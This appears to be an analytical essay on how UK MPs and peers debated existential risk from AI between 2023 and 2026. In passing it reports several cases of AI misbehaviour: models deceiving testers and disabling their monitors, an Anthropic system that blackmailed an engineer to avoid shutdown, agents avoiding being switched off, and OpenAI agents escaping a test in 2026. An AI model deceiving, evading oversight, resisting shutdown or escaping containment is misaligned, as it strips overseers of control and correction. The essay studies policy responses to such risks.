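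Nick Bostrom, whose work had made existential risk a subject of academic study, joined partway through and said he ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bob Seely, a Conservative, echoed the institute's name when he asked, "Does humanity have a future with AI?" He mentioned *The Terminator* and wondered whether AI would end up controlling people or help some people control others.

Bostrom replied that increasingly powerful general AI would bring significant risks, "including some existential risks to the survival of the human species". He said developers had to solve alignment, which would need technical advances. Even if they succeeded, a system's operators might use it to wage war. Many AI systems working for many different people might also upset the balance of society, as writing and the printing press had done.

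This outline was useful, but it was almost entirely about how things might go wrong and contained almost nothing on how people would die out. Bostrom gave no probability or date, and Seely did not ask for either.

Seely then asked about nuclear weapons. He understood that parts of Russia's system for detecting an attack were automated, and feared that an AI might recommend a first strike if it calculated that it could win. Bostrom agreed that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons would be very dangerous. But he said the "bulk of the risk" lay elsewhere, because policymakers would be reluctant to do something so obviously dangerous.

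Seely suggested "an Orwellian future" of surveillance rather than asking where the bulk of the risk did lie. He asked whether he was "missing the point slightly", and Bostrom said that surveillance was one important part of the challenge. Seely's next three questions were about using AI to read voters' moods and tailor messages to them.

When he invited the others to comment, Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, objected to the emphasis on existential risk. She thought big technology companies had fostered this emphasis, and that it might lead people to overlook bias, data theft and disinformation, which existing law could address. When Seely asked whether she feared Big Brother more than the Terminator, she answered "Neither".

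Hüsch had a fair point about current law, but her remark about the companies does not apply to Bostrom, who had studied these risks at a university for years. He also raised the subject again in terms that diplomats could use. When Henry Smith, a Conservative, asked about the danger of different countries adopting different rules, Bostrom said that variety was often healthy because countries could learn from one another's mistakes, but that a danger one country could create for everybody required shared minimum standards. He thought China was no keener than Britain to let the public make weapons of mass destruction. He proposed that developers test each new generation of models before wide release to show that it would not help people make biological weapons.

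Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chaired the session, had to end it because of a vote. He said the committee would need to return to AI "again and again", but did not say what he thought of Bostrom's warning.

### Weapons and nuclear command

The Lords appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee in early 2023 to study weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Losing control had a more ordinary meaning here than it did for Bostrom. It included a missile mistaking an ambulance for a tank, and did not require an AI that plans to escape human control.

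Lord Sedwill, the former national security adviser, gave evidence to this committee on 8 June. In the remarks the science committee later cited, he described AI as a source of military advantage and did not discuss loss of control.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It wanted people to keep control of autonomous weapons from design to use, for moral reasons and so that armed forces could obey the law. It also asked the government to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications.

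That proposal covers more than the scenario Seely had described, in which a machine controls the launch of nuclear weapons. A president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. If an AI has misread the radar, a human who makes the final decision can still start a war by mistake. Michael Ambühl, a former Swiss diplomat, had told the Foreign Affairs Committee that AI could not usefully predict a nuclear attack because there were too few past examples to learn from.

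The Communications and Digital Committee, citing the weapons report, warned under existential risk that people might come to rely on AI in nuclear strategy. But it estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 2 to 5 billion people. On those figures, humanity would survive, though the war would be the worst disaster in history.

### Who brought the question in

Parliament raised the question of catastrophe in all three inquiries. Stowell asked Blunsom and Russell about existential risk in her first question of the session. Seely asked Bostrom about it as soon as he had introduced himself, though inviting Bostrom already made the subject likely to come up. The Lords had made human control of weapons a central issue when they chose the weapons committee's subject, regardless of who first mentioned nuclear command.

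Members could therefore decide how to frame the danger and when to move on. Stowell asked witnesses to choose between "limited" and "existential", and Seely brought up *The Terminator*. Within a few questions, Harding had turned to the next three years and Seely to elections. The witnesses later returned to the larger danger, Russell when he proposed recalling models that copy themselves and Bostrom when Smith asked him about regulation.

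## November 2023: Parliament responds to the Bletchley summit

Parliament had no formal part in the Bletchley summit. Ministers and their officials chose the agenda and the guests. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, later told the science committee that they had considered inviting countries, civil society organisations, academics, universities and companies. According to Parliament's transcript, he did not mention legislators. The Bletchley declaration did not need MPs' approval because it was not a treaty. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI.

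At least one backbencher attended the summit. Ben Everitt, a Conservative who represented part of Milton Keynes, told the Commons that attending had been "a great pleasure" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023)). He asked the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, to agree that Milton Keynes was an excellent place for global events and investment. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's rights online, went to two official fringe events, on child sexual abuse and children's rights in AI. She told the Lords that children should have been at the centre of the summit, "not pushed to the fringe" (Hansard (2023)).

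Others complained about who had been left out of the summit, though nobody in these exchanges complained that Parliament itself had been. Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party (SNP) said the government seemed to have actively excluded the devolved governments, such as Scotland's. Donelan replied that AI was not a devolved matter, and that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts a few days earlier. Labour's Kevin Brennan protested on behalf of the creative industries.

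The science committee had asked in August for all twelve of its challenges to be on the summit's agenda. The summit included a session on bias and other social harms. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, thought officials had listened to civil society's concerns about their first plans, but he did not mention the committee.

### Before and just after the summit

On 24 October, the day Nick Bostrom told the Foreign Affairs Committee about risks to the survival of the species, eight peers questioned Viscount Camrose about AI. They asked about trade, health data, skills and the use of AI in Whitehall, and none mentioned extinction (Hansard (2023)). Viscount Colville of Culross asked whether developers should be allowed to make software that impersonates politicians. Camrose called deepfakes "extremely worrying" but saw no way for Britain to ban the technology alone, since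 people could develop it anywhere.

Lord Clement-Jones quoted Stuart Russell's remark that there were more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies. Camrose answered that it was too early to regulate AI because nobody yet understood it well enough. But when Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, asked about voluntary guidelines for the big companies, he said that the agreement the White House had already secured "needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary". He expected the summit to discuss this, but the companies' promises were still voluntary when it ended.

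Two days later Sunak gave a speech about the dangers of AI, including superintelligence. According to Computer Weekly, he said people need not lose sleep over that risk "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did.

After the summit, MPs mostly praised it. In PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*, Matt Warman said that only Britain could have brought China, the United States and the European Union together. Robert Buckland, a Conservative former justice secretary, was encouraged that more summits would follow, because this suggested that the first "wasn't just a publicity stunt". He wanted ministers to look next at particular sectors, including the courts, where deepfakes were already a problem.

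Greg Clark welcomed the companies' agreement to let governments test their models. He said that a government that found something dangerous in a model would have to act, "but the mechanism for acting has not been determined". This matters at least as much for extinction as for lesser harms, because a test that finds a dangerous model is of little use if the company may release it anyway.

### 8 November: the science committee questions Matt Clifford

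Clark had expected to question Donelan on 8 November. Instead the committee heard from Mian and from Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, whose appointment ended two days later. The committee's notice of the hearing mentioned concern about "potentially existential threats" from frontier AI, then listed bias, misrepresentation, misleading material and open-source models as the urgent matters (UK Parliament).

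None of the members' 103 questions was about extinction or Clifford's remark in June that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years. Clark had relied on that forecast when he demanded action in August, but he did not use this chance to ask Clifford whether he still believed it, and on what evidence.

Clifford said that he and his colleagues worried about whether AI could help someone carry out a large cyber-attack or plan a biological attack from start to finish. He called these "open questions" and thought the risk from existing models was "relatively low". He gave no new date or estimate of deaths.

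His main argument for concentrating on frontier AI was the growth in investment. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford called the present moment "the calm before the storm" and expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More spending generally produced a more capable model, but nobody, including its makers, could predict what it would be able to do.

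This is a good reason to test new models early. Regulators can already look for bias in recruitment programs that employers use, but they cannot observe the abilities of an unfinished model. This difference does not justify neglecting the recruitment programs, and Clifford did not claim that it did. When Clark asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford said it was and described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

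Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, saying twelve months was a long time in AI. Mian agreed and said press reports had "massively oversold" the split between groups that cared about present harms and those "more focused on existential risks". This was the only use of the word "existential" at the hearing.

Clark was not satisfied, because agreeing that bias was a safety issue did not commit the government to doing anything about it. He pointed out that the new American safety institute would give regulators technical guidance on issues such as discrimination by algorithms, and that the White House was drafting detailed rules for its own agencies. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to report how they used algorithms, but it had produced only six reports. Clark suggested that Britain was behind. Mian replied, "On safety, we are moving very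 quickly." That was true only if "safety" meant testing frontier models, which was narrower than the meaning Clifford had just accepted.

Clark then asked which regulator would stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission, but could not say whether it had the powers it needed. The department had therefore not finished checking regulators' powers when ministers decided that no AI bill was necessary. Clark said it would be a "bizarre remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed changing.

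Clifford defended the government better than Mian had. He said that AI mostly made familiar harms easier and more common, so a regulator might need more staff and skills rather than new powers. For example, the Electoral Commission presumably already dealt with faked photographs. But he made an exception for general-purpose AI, the subject of the summit, so his argument gave no reason to do without a law on frontier models.

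### What the other members asked

Dawn Butler asked whether the summit's declaration was binding, and Clifford said it was not. She also asked whether the companies had promised full access to their models. Clifford said they had agreed to tests for extreme risks to national security before release, but "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He added that the government was not asking for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because most users would not have them either.

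Stephen Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the tests. He was worried about giving an advantage to people with bad intentions. Clifford said ChatGPT did not carry knowledge from one conversation to another, and that the companies had agreed not to use the testers' questions in future versions. He also said testers had to anticipate what "a bad actor might do", meaning a person. Michael Cohen had described a different problem in January, that a capable machine might behave well because it was being watched. Mian mentioned that one summit session had discussed how far AI systems could act independently of the people controlling them, but nobody asked what the participants had concluded.

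Tracey Crouch came closest to expressing fear. She said that she had found witnesses' descriptions of AI's potential harms "quite frightening", and that Mian's answers did not give her much confidence. She may have been thinking of Cohen, who had told her that AI could kill everyone, but she did not say so. She asked for a narrow AI bill. Katherine Fletcher, who in February had pressed the companies about planning systems that might escape human control, now wanted to be sure that safety rules would not overwhelm small firms. Clifford assured her that the burden would fall on the few companies building the largest models.

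Near the end, Metcalfe asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford said it hardly mattered, because someone killed by a "killer robot" would not care whether it was sentient. He said nobody knew how to make a machine conscious, but people did know how to make one that achieves goals in an uncertain environment. He added that some very intelligent people in the field thought human-level AI was "totally possible" within the decade. In August the committee had dismissed AI sentience and independent decisions by AI together, and Clifford's answer gave its members a good reason to separate them.

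Before the hearing ended, Clark asked for the department's assessment of whether the data protection regulator had enough powers, and Mian agreed that the department could address this. Clark wrote to Donelan about AI governance on 10 November, and she replied on 24 November (UK Parliament).

### 9 November: Donelan's statement to the Commons

Donelan described the danger to MPs in stronger terms than Paul Scully had in June. She said the government could not "ignore or dismiss the countless experts" who said there were "risks of humans losing control". She also warned that some models' outputs could become completely unpredictable, and that AI might concentrate power in a few hands or threaten international security. But she did not use the words "existential" or "extinction", or say whether humans could regain control.

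Twelve members replied.

| Member | Main subject | On legislation or regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Rodda (Labour front bench) | Weapons, public services, computing power | Wanted binding rules for the most powerful models |
| Greg Clark (Conservative) | Risks from AI already in use | Asked Donelan to think again about a bill |
| Richard Thomson (SNP) | Exclusion of devolved governments | Nothing specific |
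| Katherine Fletcher (Conservative) | Cyber-security in Lancashire | Nothing |
| Kevin Brennan (Labour) | Creative industries | Nothing |
| Ben Everitt (Conservative) | Milton Keynes | Nothing |
| Jamie Stone (Liberal Democrat) | Co-operation between parties | Asked for talks on future legislation |
| Luke Evans (Conservative) | Speed of the AI Safety Institute | Asked how rules could keep pace with innovation |
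| Stephen Doughty (Labour) | Hostile states using AI as a weapon | Said Britain had often lagged behind |
| Bob Blackman (Conservative) | Jobs and the benefits of AI | Nothing |
| Neale Hanvey (Alba) | Medical diagnosis and pandemics | Nothing |
| Deidre Brock (SNP) | Exclusion of devolved governments | Asked why ministers had been "caught napping" |

Under the rule applied to the peers in July, none of the twelve raised existential risk. Brennan used the word "existential", but about the future of the creative industries. Rodda and Doughty spoke of chemical and biological weapons, which could cause a catastrophe, but did not suggest that humanity might not survive. Donelan, the minister, is the only borderline case of someone who argued that the risk was real, since she told the House to take loss of control seriously and cited experts. In the Lords debate, half of the speakers had raised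 existential risk.

No MP told Donelan that she was exaggerating the risk, although Clark and Robin Millar had disputed headlines about AI disaster in June. This may be partly because members had time for only one question each, and many used it on their constituencies or a favourite cause. Blackman was the only one to discuss job losses, and he did so cheerfully, noting that Britain had almost full employment. Nobody mentioned deepfakes, although Clark had asked Mian about them the day before.

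Rodda made the sharpest criticism. He quoted Sunak's recent warning that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and said the public would be confused that the prime minister spoke of such dangers but was in no rush to regulate. He asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced models to join the voluntary scheme, and what it would do if an existing member stopped co-operating. He also noted that the King's Speech two days earlier had included a bill on London's pedicabs (cycle taxis) but none on frontier AI.

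Donelan did not answer either question about the companies. She said that a law would take about a year, but the next models would arrive within six months. This was a good argument for getting the companies' agreement first, but the government could have started on a bill as well, and the year needed to pass a law was a reason to begin early if one might be needed.

### The Lords and the King's Speech

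The King's Speech had one sentence on AI, promising that Britain would continue to lead international discussions on developing it safely. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), Clark called the lack of an AI bill a missed opportunity and repeated the August report's warning that other countries would set the rules first.

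Peers discussed the lack of an AI bill on 14 November, according to Hansard's *House of Lords* (2023). Lord Bassam of Brighton asked whether ministers would follow the United States, where President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI. Camrose said the government had not ruled out legislation if there was "evidence of substantial risks" that other measures could not address. Clement-Jones asked whether he was embarrassed that pedicabs seemed to have priority over AI. Camrose said he was "not embarrassed in the slightest", and cited Yann LeCun of Meta as saying that regulating AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925.

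The comparison, as Camrose reported it, weakens his case. Airlines were already carrying passengers in 1925, and Britain had passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920. Parliament made rules for the aircraft of the day without waiting to understand jet engines, and it changed the rules as aircraft changed.

Camrose had also told Bassam that a report led by Yoshua Bengio would supply evidence for any future law. In July, Lord Fairfax of Cameron had cited Bengio as someone who thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within twenty years. To justify waiting, however, Camrose relied on a scientist who dismissed the danger.

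No peer mentioned extinction during the question. In the debate on the King's Speech that followed, Kidron was the only one of the first eleven speakers to discuss existential threats, and she disliked the phrase. She said it made for "fabulous headlines" but "rather disempowers the rest of us". She thought industry lobbyists had long presented technology as exceptional to escape responsibility for its harms. Under the July rule she counts as a doubter, because she distrusted the people giving the warnings.

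Kidron had a point that such language may make people feel powerless against a superhuman machine, but that effect has little bearing on whether the threat is real. She also recalled that people had contained inventions "that have the capability of annihilating us", which suggests that people can take such a threat seriously without despairing. Her example of a gap in the law was more immediate. Someone had used AI to create more than 20,000 images of child sexual abuse in a few hours. The images were illegal, but no law covered the software that made them.

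Lord Griffiths of Burry Port was preoccupied with the word "safely" in the King's Speech. He described the Pugwash conferences, where physicists with ethical concerns about their work met after the Second World War, and said they had led to treaties on nuclear weapons. He wanted a similar "authoritative voice from within" AI. He did not mention Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, who had been warning about AI for months.

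Lord Willetts, a Conservative former science minister, gave the best argument against new laws. He said that general laws already apply to new technology, and that building a biological weapon is a crime whether or not the builder uses AI. This is true, but such a law punishes the terrorist and does not require the company that supplied the AI to test it before release. It also would not apply to a company that accidentally lost control of an AI system.

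### Why grave warnings did not lead to a bill

Ministers could reasonably think the danger serious and still want to study it before writing a law. They were paying for that study. Mian told the committee that the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at that level until the end of the decade. A minister can change a badly designed research project fairly quickly, whereas amending a bad law can take years.

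The ministers' case was weaker on enforcement. Donelan told MPs that the safe development of frontier AI "cannot be left to chance or private actors alone", yet the testing agreement she called "a game changer" depended on private companies continuing to co-operate. Parliament could have required companies to submit their models for testing before deciding which results should prevent a release. Camrose's demand for evidence was hard to apply to loss of control, because the first conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself, and he did not say what lesser evidence would be enough.

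Most of the members who asked for a law had reasons other than extinction risk. Clark wanted regulators to have up-to-date powers and Britain to set an example abroad. Lord Browne of Ladyton, who had called AI a potentially existential risk in July, now argued that British companies would end up following American and European rules while Britain had none of its own. Neither a duty on existing regulators nor Kidron's proposed ban on abusive software would have done much to reduce the risk of extinction.

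Labour's proposal would have done more. Jones told the Lords that a Labour government would urgently introduce binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful models. Without it, she said, these models might spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. She did not mention losing control of AI, but a regulator with the power to inspect a model for knowledge of weapons could also check whether the model tried to deceive its testers or copy itself to another computer. Labour's front bench was asking for the sort of law that people worried about extinction wanted, for reasons that would also appeal to people who thought the risk of extinction absurd.

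On 14 November, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, told the Lords that he would have to concentrate on the technology measures missing from the King's Speech (Holmes, in *King's Speech*). He introduced his own AI bill on 22 November, without waiting for either party.

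## 2024 to 2026: how the positions of 2023 fared

### The Holmes Bill, March 2024

Lord Holmes of Richmond's AI bill had its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, in the Lords on 22 March 2024. It would have put principles from the White Paper into law and set up a small AI authority to look for gaps in regulators' powers. Companies would have had to appoint a responsible officer for AI, label products that used AI and report any copyrighted work they used.

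Holmes gave social, democratic and economic reasons for a law, according to Hansard. He asked peers to imagine being on the wrong end of an AI decision about a job, a loan or a liver transplant. He thought it understandable that the Bletchley summit had concentrated on safety, and wanted Parliament to deal next with the AI already affecting people's lives. The bill, as he described it, would not have required companies to test powerful models before releasing them.

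Peers could therefore support the bill without having any view on extinction, and the opening speakers mostly had other reasons for wanting a law. In July 2023 Viscount Chandos had said nobody should lightly dismiss the existential risk. In this debate he mentioned it only to call Sunak's position "incoherent", because Sunak spoke of an existential threat but saw no need for a new regulator. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, liked the bill's simplicity and saw "nothing wrong with self-regulation". A Conservative colleague of Holmes hoped the search for gaps would survive even if the rest of the bill did not.

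The bill had not become law by the general election of July 2024. On 4 June 2026 Holmes opened another debate by saying there was a case for an AI bill covering every sector. He complained that the government, by then Labour, preferred to "wait and see", according to Westminster Brief, which republishes the Hansard text.

### The science committee rewrites its twelfth challenge

The science committee agreed its final report on AI on 23 May 2024, the day after Sunak called the election. In the report, published on 28 May, the committee kept all twelve challenges from its August 2023 version but reworded the last one, which had begun "Some people think". The committee now gave its own view, that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and added that policy should mainly deal with "the here and now".

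The members explained the danger better than they had in August. They said people might lose control by handing over more and more decisions until they could not take them back, or because AI systems might actively seek influence. They also cited findings that some AI agents may gather resources and avoid being switched off because this helps them reach their goals. Michael Cohen had told them much the same in January 2023, but they credited a paper written for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

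The committee concluded that the White Paper's description of existential risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared to be accurate. One paragraph earlier, it had quoted the Seoul paper's statement that experts had no consensus on how likely such risks were. Disagreement among experts is a reason to be unsure of the probability rather than to call it low, and the committee gave no other reason for its conclusion.

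The committee wanted the security services to lead on existential risk, with help from the AI Safety Institute, while regulators dealt with present harms. It said countries should discuss existential risk at AI summits if the risk became more acute, but did not say who would decide that it had, or on what evidence. The committee was "unconvinced" that a global system for governing AI was realistic or desirable, so it was unclear what a summit could do about a danger that crosses borders.

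The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also softened its demand for legislation. In August 2023 it had wanted a bill within months, but now it wanted the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if the existing approach proved inadequate. Its firmest proposal was for ministers to name any company that had refused to let the institute test a model before release. Greg Clark repeated this in the committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, which did not mention existential risk and called the "black box" perhaps the most far-reaching challenge.

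Labour won the election, so its ministers wrote the reply in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), dated 10 January. They promised more than the committee had asked for. They agreed that Britain needed a law on AI and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) by SCL, a society of technology lawyers. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the consultation that spring. A year later, Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that he had seen "neither consultation nor draft legislation".

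### December 2025: an MP argues that AI could end the species

Six of the nine MPs who spoke in the June 2023 debate left the Commons at the 2024 election. Dawn Butler chaired the Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, so she did not make a speech.

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and engineer, opened the debate. He urged MPs to read a briefing from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, and thanked two of its members for helping him prepare. He promised to cover the good, the bad and "the potential end of the world", according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

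Unlike any MP in June 2023, Mohamed read out the extinction statement and said that AI might "cause the end of our species". He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who put the existential threat at more than 50%. Mohamed feared that a superintelligence would keep improving itself until people could no longer stop it.

Mohamed's examples were also better than Matt Warman's drone, which had never flown. One was CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. It made alliances with human players and broke them when this gave it an advantage. But deceiving people in a game that rewards deceit is very different from exterminating them, and Mohamed relied on expert opinion for the rest of his argument.

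Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, made the most far-reaching request: that Britain bring the United States and China together to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under democratic control. He said the testing group Apollo Research had found an OpenAI model trying to deceive its users and disable the mechanisms that monitored it.

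As in 2023, most of the 16 speakers had other concerns, such as fraud, novelists' copyright, chatbots that give children dangerous advice, and assumptions about women built into AI. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, told the House about an AI version of himself that had answered constituents' questions. It wrote dating profiles and faulty haikus about Nigel Farage when its limits were loose, but strict limits left it not much use. Besides Mohamed, only the Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, used the word "existential". He thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI.

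Spencer's objection is strong against a treaty that relies on trust but weaker against one with inspections. It also overlooks that a hostile state might fear losing control of its own AI, a point Lord Watson of Wyre Forest had made in July 2023.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister, did not mention extinction or superintelligence. He said regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use". The Conservative minister Paul Scully had given a similar answer in February 2023, when he said the government would concentrate on how people used AI rather than on the technology. Narayan also said the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had tested more than 30 models. He would not say when a bill might come. When asked for a global prohibition, he said Britain was working with its allies at the G7 and the United Nations.

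### "Eleven"

A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, questioned two American professors. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He asked the witnesses how concerned they were about superintelligent AI on a scale of one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said "Eleven", according to the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). When Swayne asked whether he should build a bunker, Yampolskiy told him that bunkers did not help against superintelligence.

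Yampolskiy went further than Cohen, who thought that banning one class of algorithm could reduce the danger while work on other AI continued. Yampolskiy saw no way to control a superintelligence of any design and wanted nobody to build one. He proposed limiting the data developers could use to train AI, since a system trained only on DNA might solve biological problems without becoming good at everything. He admitted that this would "at best" delay the problem.

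Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, put his worry at four or five. He was sceptical about superintelligence but told members not to let his five discourage them from "listening to the 11s". Nobody asked either man how probable he thought extinction was. In September 2026 the committee called for a new AI law and an oversight body covering the whole supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

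### January 2026: Fairfax asks for a ban

In July 2023 Lord Fairfax of Cameron spent five minutes on extinction and then asked for audits and risk assessments. On 8 January 2026 he led his own debate, prompted by a warning from the head of MI5 about AI that might "evade human oversight and control". According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he demanded that the government say publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it.

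Fairfax now proposed measures in proportion to the danger he feared, but he still explained little about how it would arise. To explain why people could not just pull the plug, he referred peers to the film *Ex Machina*. When Stephen Metcalfe asked Cohen the same question in 2023, Cohen gave a better answer, that a clever machine would behave well until nobody could switch it off.

Three of the 13 speakers used the word "extinction": Fairfax, the Conservative Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park and Labour's Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick. Several others feared that people would lose control of AI. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, thought Fairfax's estimate of five years to act was too optimistic. The Green Party's Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. She worried more about dependence on fragile networks, as Lord Rees of Ludlow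 had in 2023, and described a power cut that had just hit 45,000 households in Berlin.

In the July 2023 debate, four of 28 speakers argued that the risk was real and five doubted it. Support looks stronger in the 2026 debate, but Fairfax chose its subject, so people who shared his concern were more likely to attend.

Some of the peers also had help from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Fairfax thanked it for supporting him with his speech, and Ritchie credited its briefings for her view that no technical solution was in sight. Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because other speakers had already used them. This doesn't make the arguments worse, but several speeches that draw on the same briefing are weaker evidence of spreading concern than the same number of peers reaching the conclusion separately.

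Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that some experts expected artificial general intelligence by 2030 and that ministers were preparing for rapid progress. He mentioned £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He did not accept or reject any of Fairfax's three demands. Clement-Jones asked whether regulating AI at the point of use gave its developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had many layers and the government was still working out which to regulate, according to Westminster Brief.

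Several peers had moved a long way since 2023:

| Peer | Position in 2023 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | Warned of extinction but proposed mild rules | Wanted a ban on superintelligence |
| Clement-Jones | Used Sunak's talk of existential risk to demand stronger rules | Supported a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe |
| Viscount Camrose | As a minister, said it was too early to regulate | In opposition, wanted global safety standards and a shared definition of AGI |
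| Baroness Kidron | Said talk of existential threats made people feel powerless | Called AI outgrowing its makers a "fundamental question", but blamed companies' lack of accountability |
| Baroness Harding | Turned a discussion of superintelligence back to immediate risks | Wanted an inquiry into what advanced AI ought to do |

Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords' 2018 inquiry into AI, changed the most. By 2026 he had joined an international call for "red lines" on AI and said he was "increasingly alarmed".

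### Would a moratorium work?

Peers returned to superintelligence three more times in the next four weeks. They asked ministers an oral question on 26 January (Westminster Brief), and on 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, led another short debate, on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament). He too thanked ControlAI. Clement-Jones said that more than 100 MPs and peers backed the group's campaign, which also called for licences for advanced AI and proof of safety before release.

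This debate was more useful than Fairfax's because peers disagreed about whether a ban could work. Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed to ban chemical weapons. Clement-Jones cited the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium could not be enforced. He instead asked the government to consult on regulating general AI and to weigh legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing (Westminster Brief).

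The Conservative front bench objected that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it while Britain held back. That would be a serious problem for a ban by Britain alone, but Hunt was asking for an international one. It is also doubtful that superintelligence would be so easy to hide. Three weeks earlier Goldsmith had explained that the most advanced AI needs scarce chips and massive data centres, and had asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Al-Qaeda would have trouble getting the chips or the electricity. The objection would be stronger if better algorithms made powerful AI cheap to build.

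On 3 February Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with a significant impact on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament). In 2023 the White Paper had classed existential risk from AGI as improbable and given no date. Ministers were now willing to discuss superintelligence and when it might arrive, but still had no bill.

### Escaped agents and a call for a "power to stop"

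In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan about this in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

The escape exposed a weakness in the government's approach of regulating AI at the point of use. Such rules apply when a hospital or a bank uses AI, but the agents escaped earlier, while their makers were still testing them.

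That month more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). American legislators had a similar bill before them (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The signatories were a small minority of Parliament, but no member had asked for such a ban in the two main debates of 2023.

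Ministers kept giving the same answer. In May Narayan listed regulation at the point of use among his three main measures, and just afterwards an MP cited warnings of existential risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats" (Westminster Brief). In September Goldsmith asked what ministers were discussing with other governments about superintelligence. In a written answer on 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield acknowledged "serious risks" and again referred to existing regulators.

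The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then went further than any Commons committee had in 2023. Its chair was Liam Byrne, who had run the October 2023 session with Nick Bostrom. The committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Among other things, there was no legal right to inspect models, no controls on what companies do with AI internally, and no "power to stop". In an incident like the one in July, internal controls could help to prevent an escape, and a power to stop could limit the damage.

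On the same day, the *Cambrian News* announced that Lake would lead a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). On 30 November, Burnham warned the Liaison Committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction, and said he wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control (Self (2026), *Burnham*). Sunak had told the same committee in 2023 only that undiscovered abilities "kind of" trended towards existential risk. Burnham was clearer about what might go wrong, though his government had rejected Sobel's ban two months earlier.

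### Four claims from 2023

Some of what members said or quoted in 2023 can now be compared with what happened.

| Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Richard Ngo, quoted by Fairfax: by the end of 2025 AI would probably know it was a machine and build most apps unaided | Held |
| Matt Clifford: within two years AI could be behind weapons that "kill many humans" | Did not happen |
| Robin Millar: the cost of hardware would stop AI from catching people unawares | Right about the cost, wrong about the surprise |
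| Science committee: AI cannot make independent decisions | Failed |

Ngo's forecast was good. By the end of 2025 people who could not program were using AI to write and publish ordinary apps. Models could also use facts about their own situation, though whether AI "understands" anything is a harder question. Goldsmith described an experiment in which an Anthropic system, told that it was going to be shut down, tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. Ngo had also expected AI to remain unable to copy itself out of secure servers in 2025. The July 2026 escape does not prove him wrong, because it came after his deadline and leaving the limits of a test is not necessarily the same as copying itself out of a secure server.

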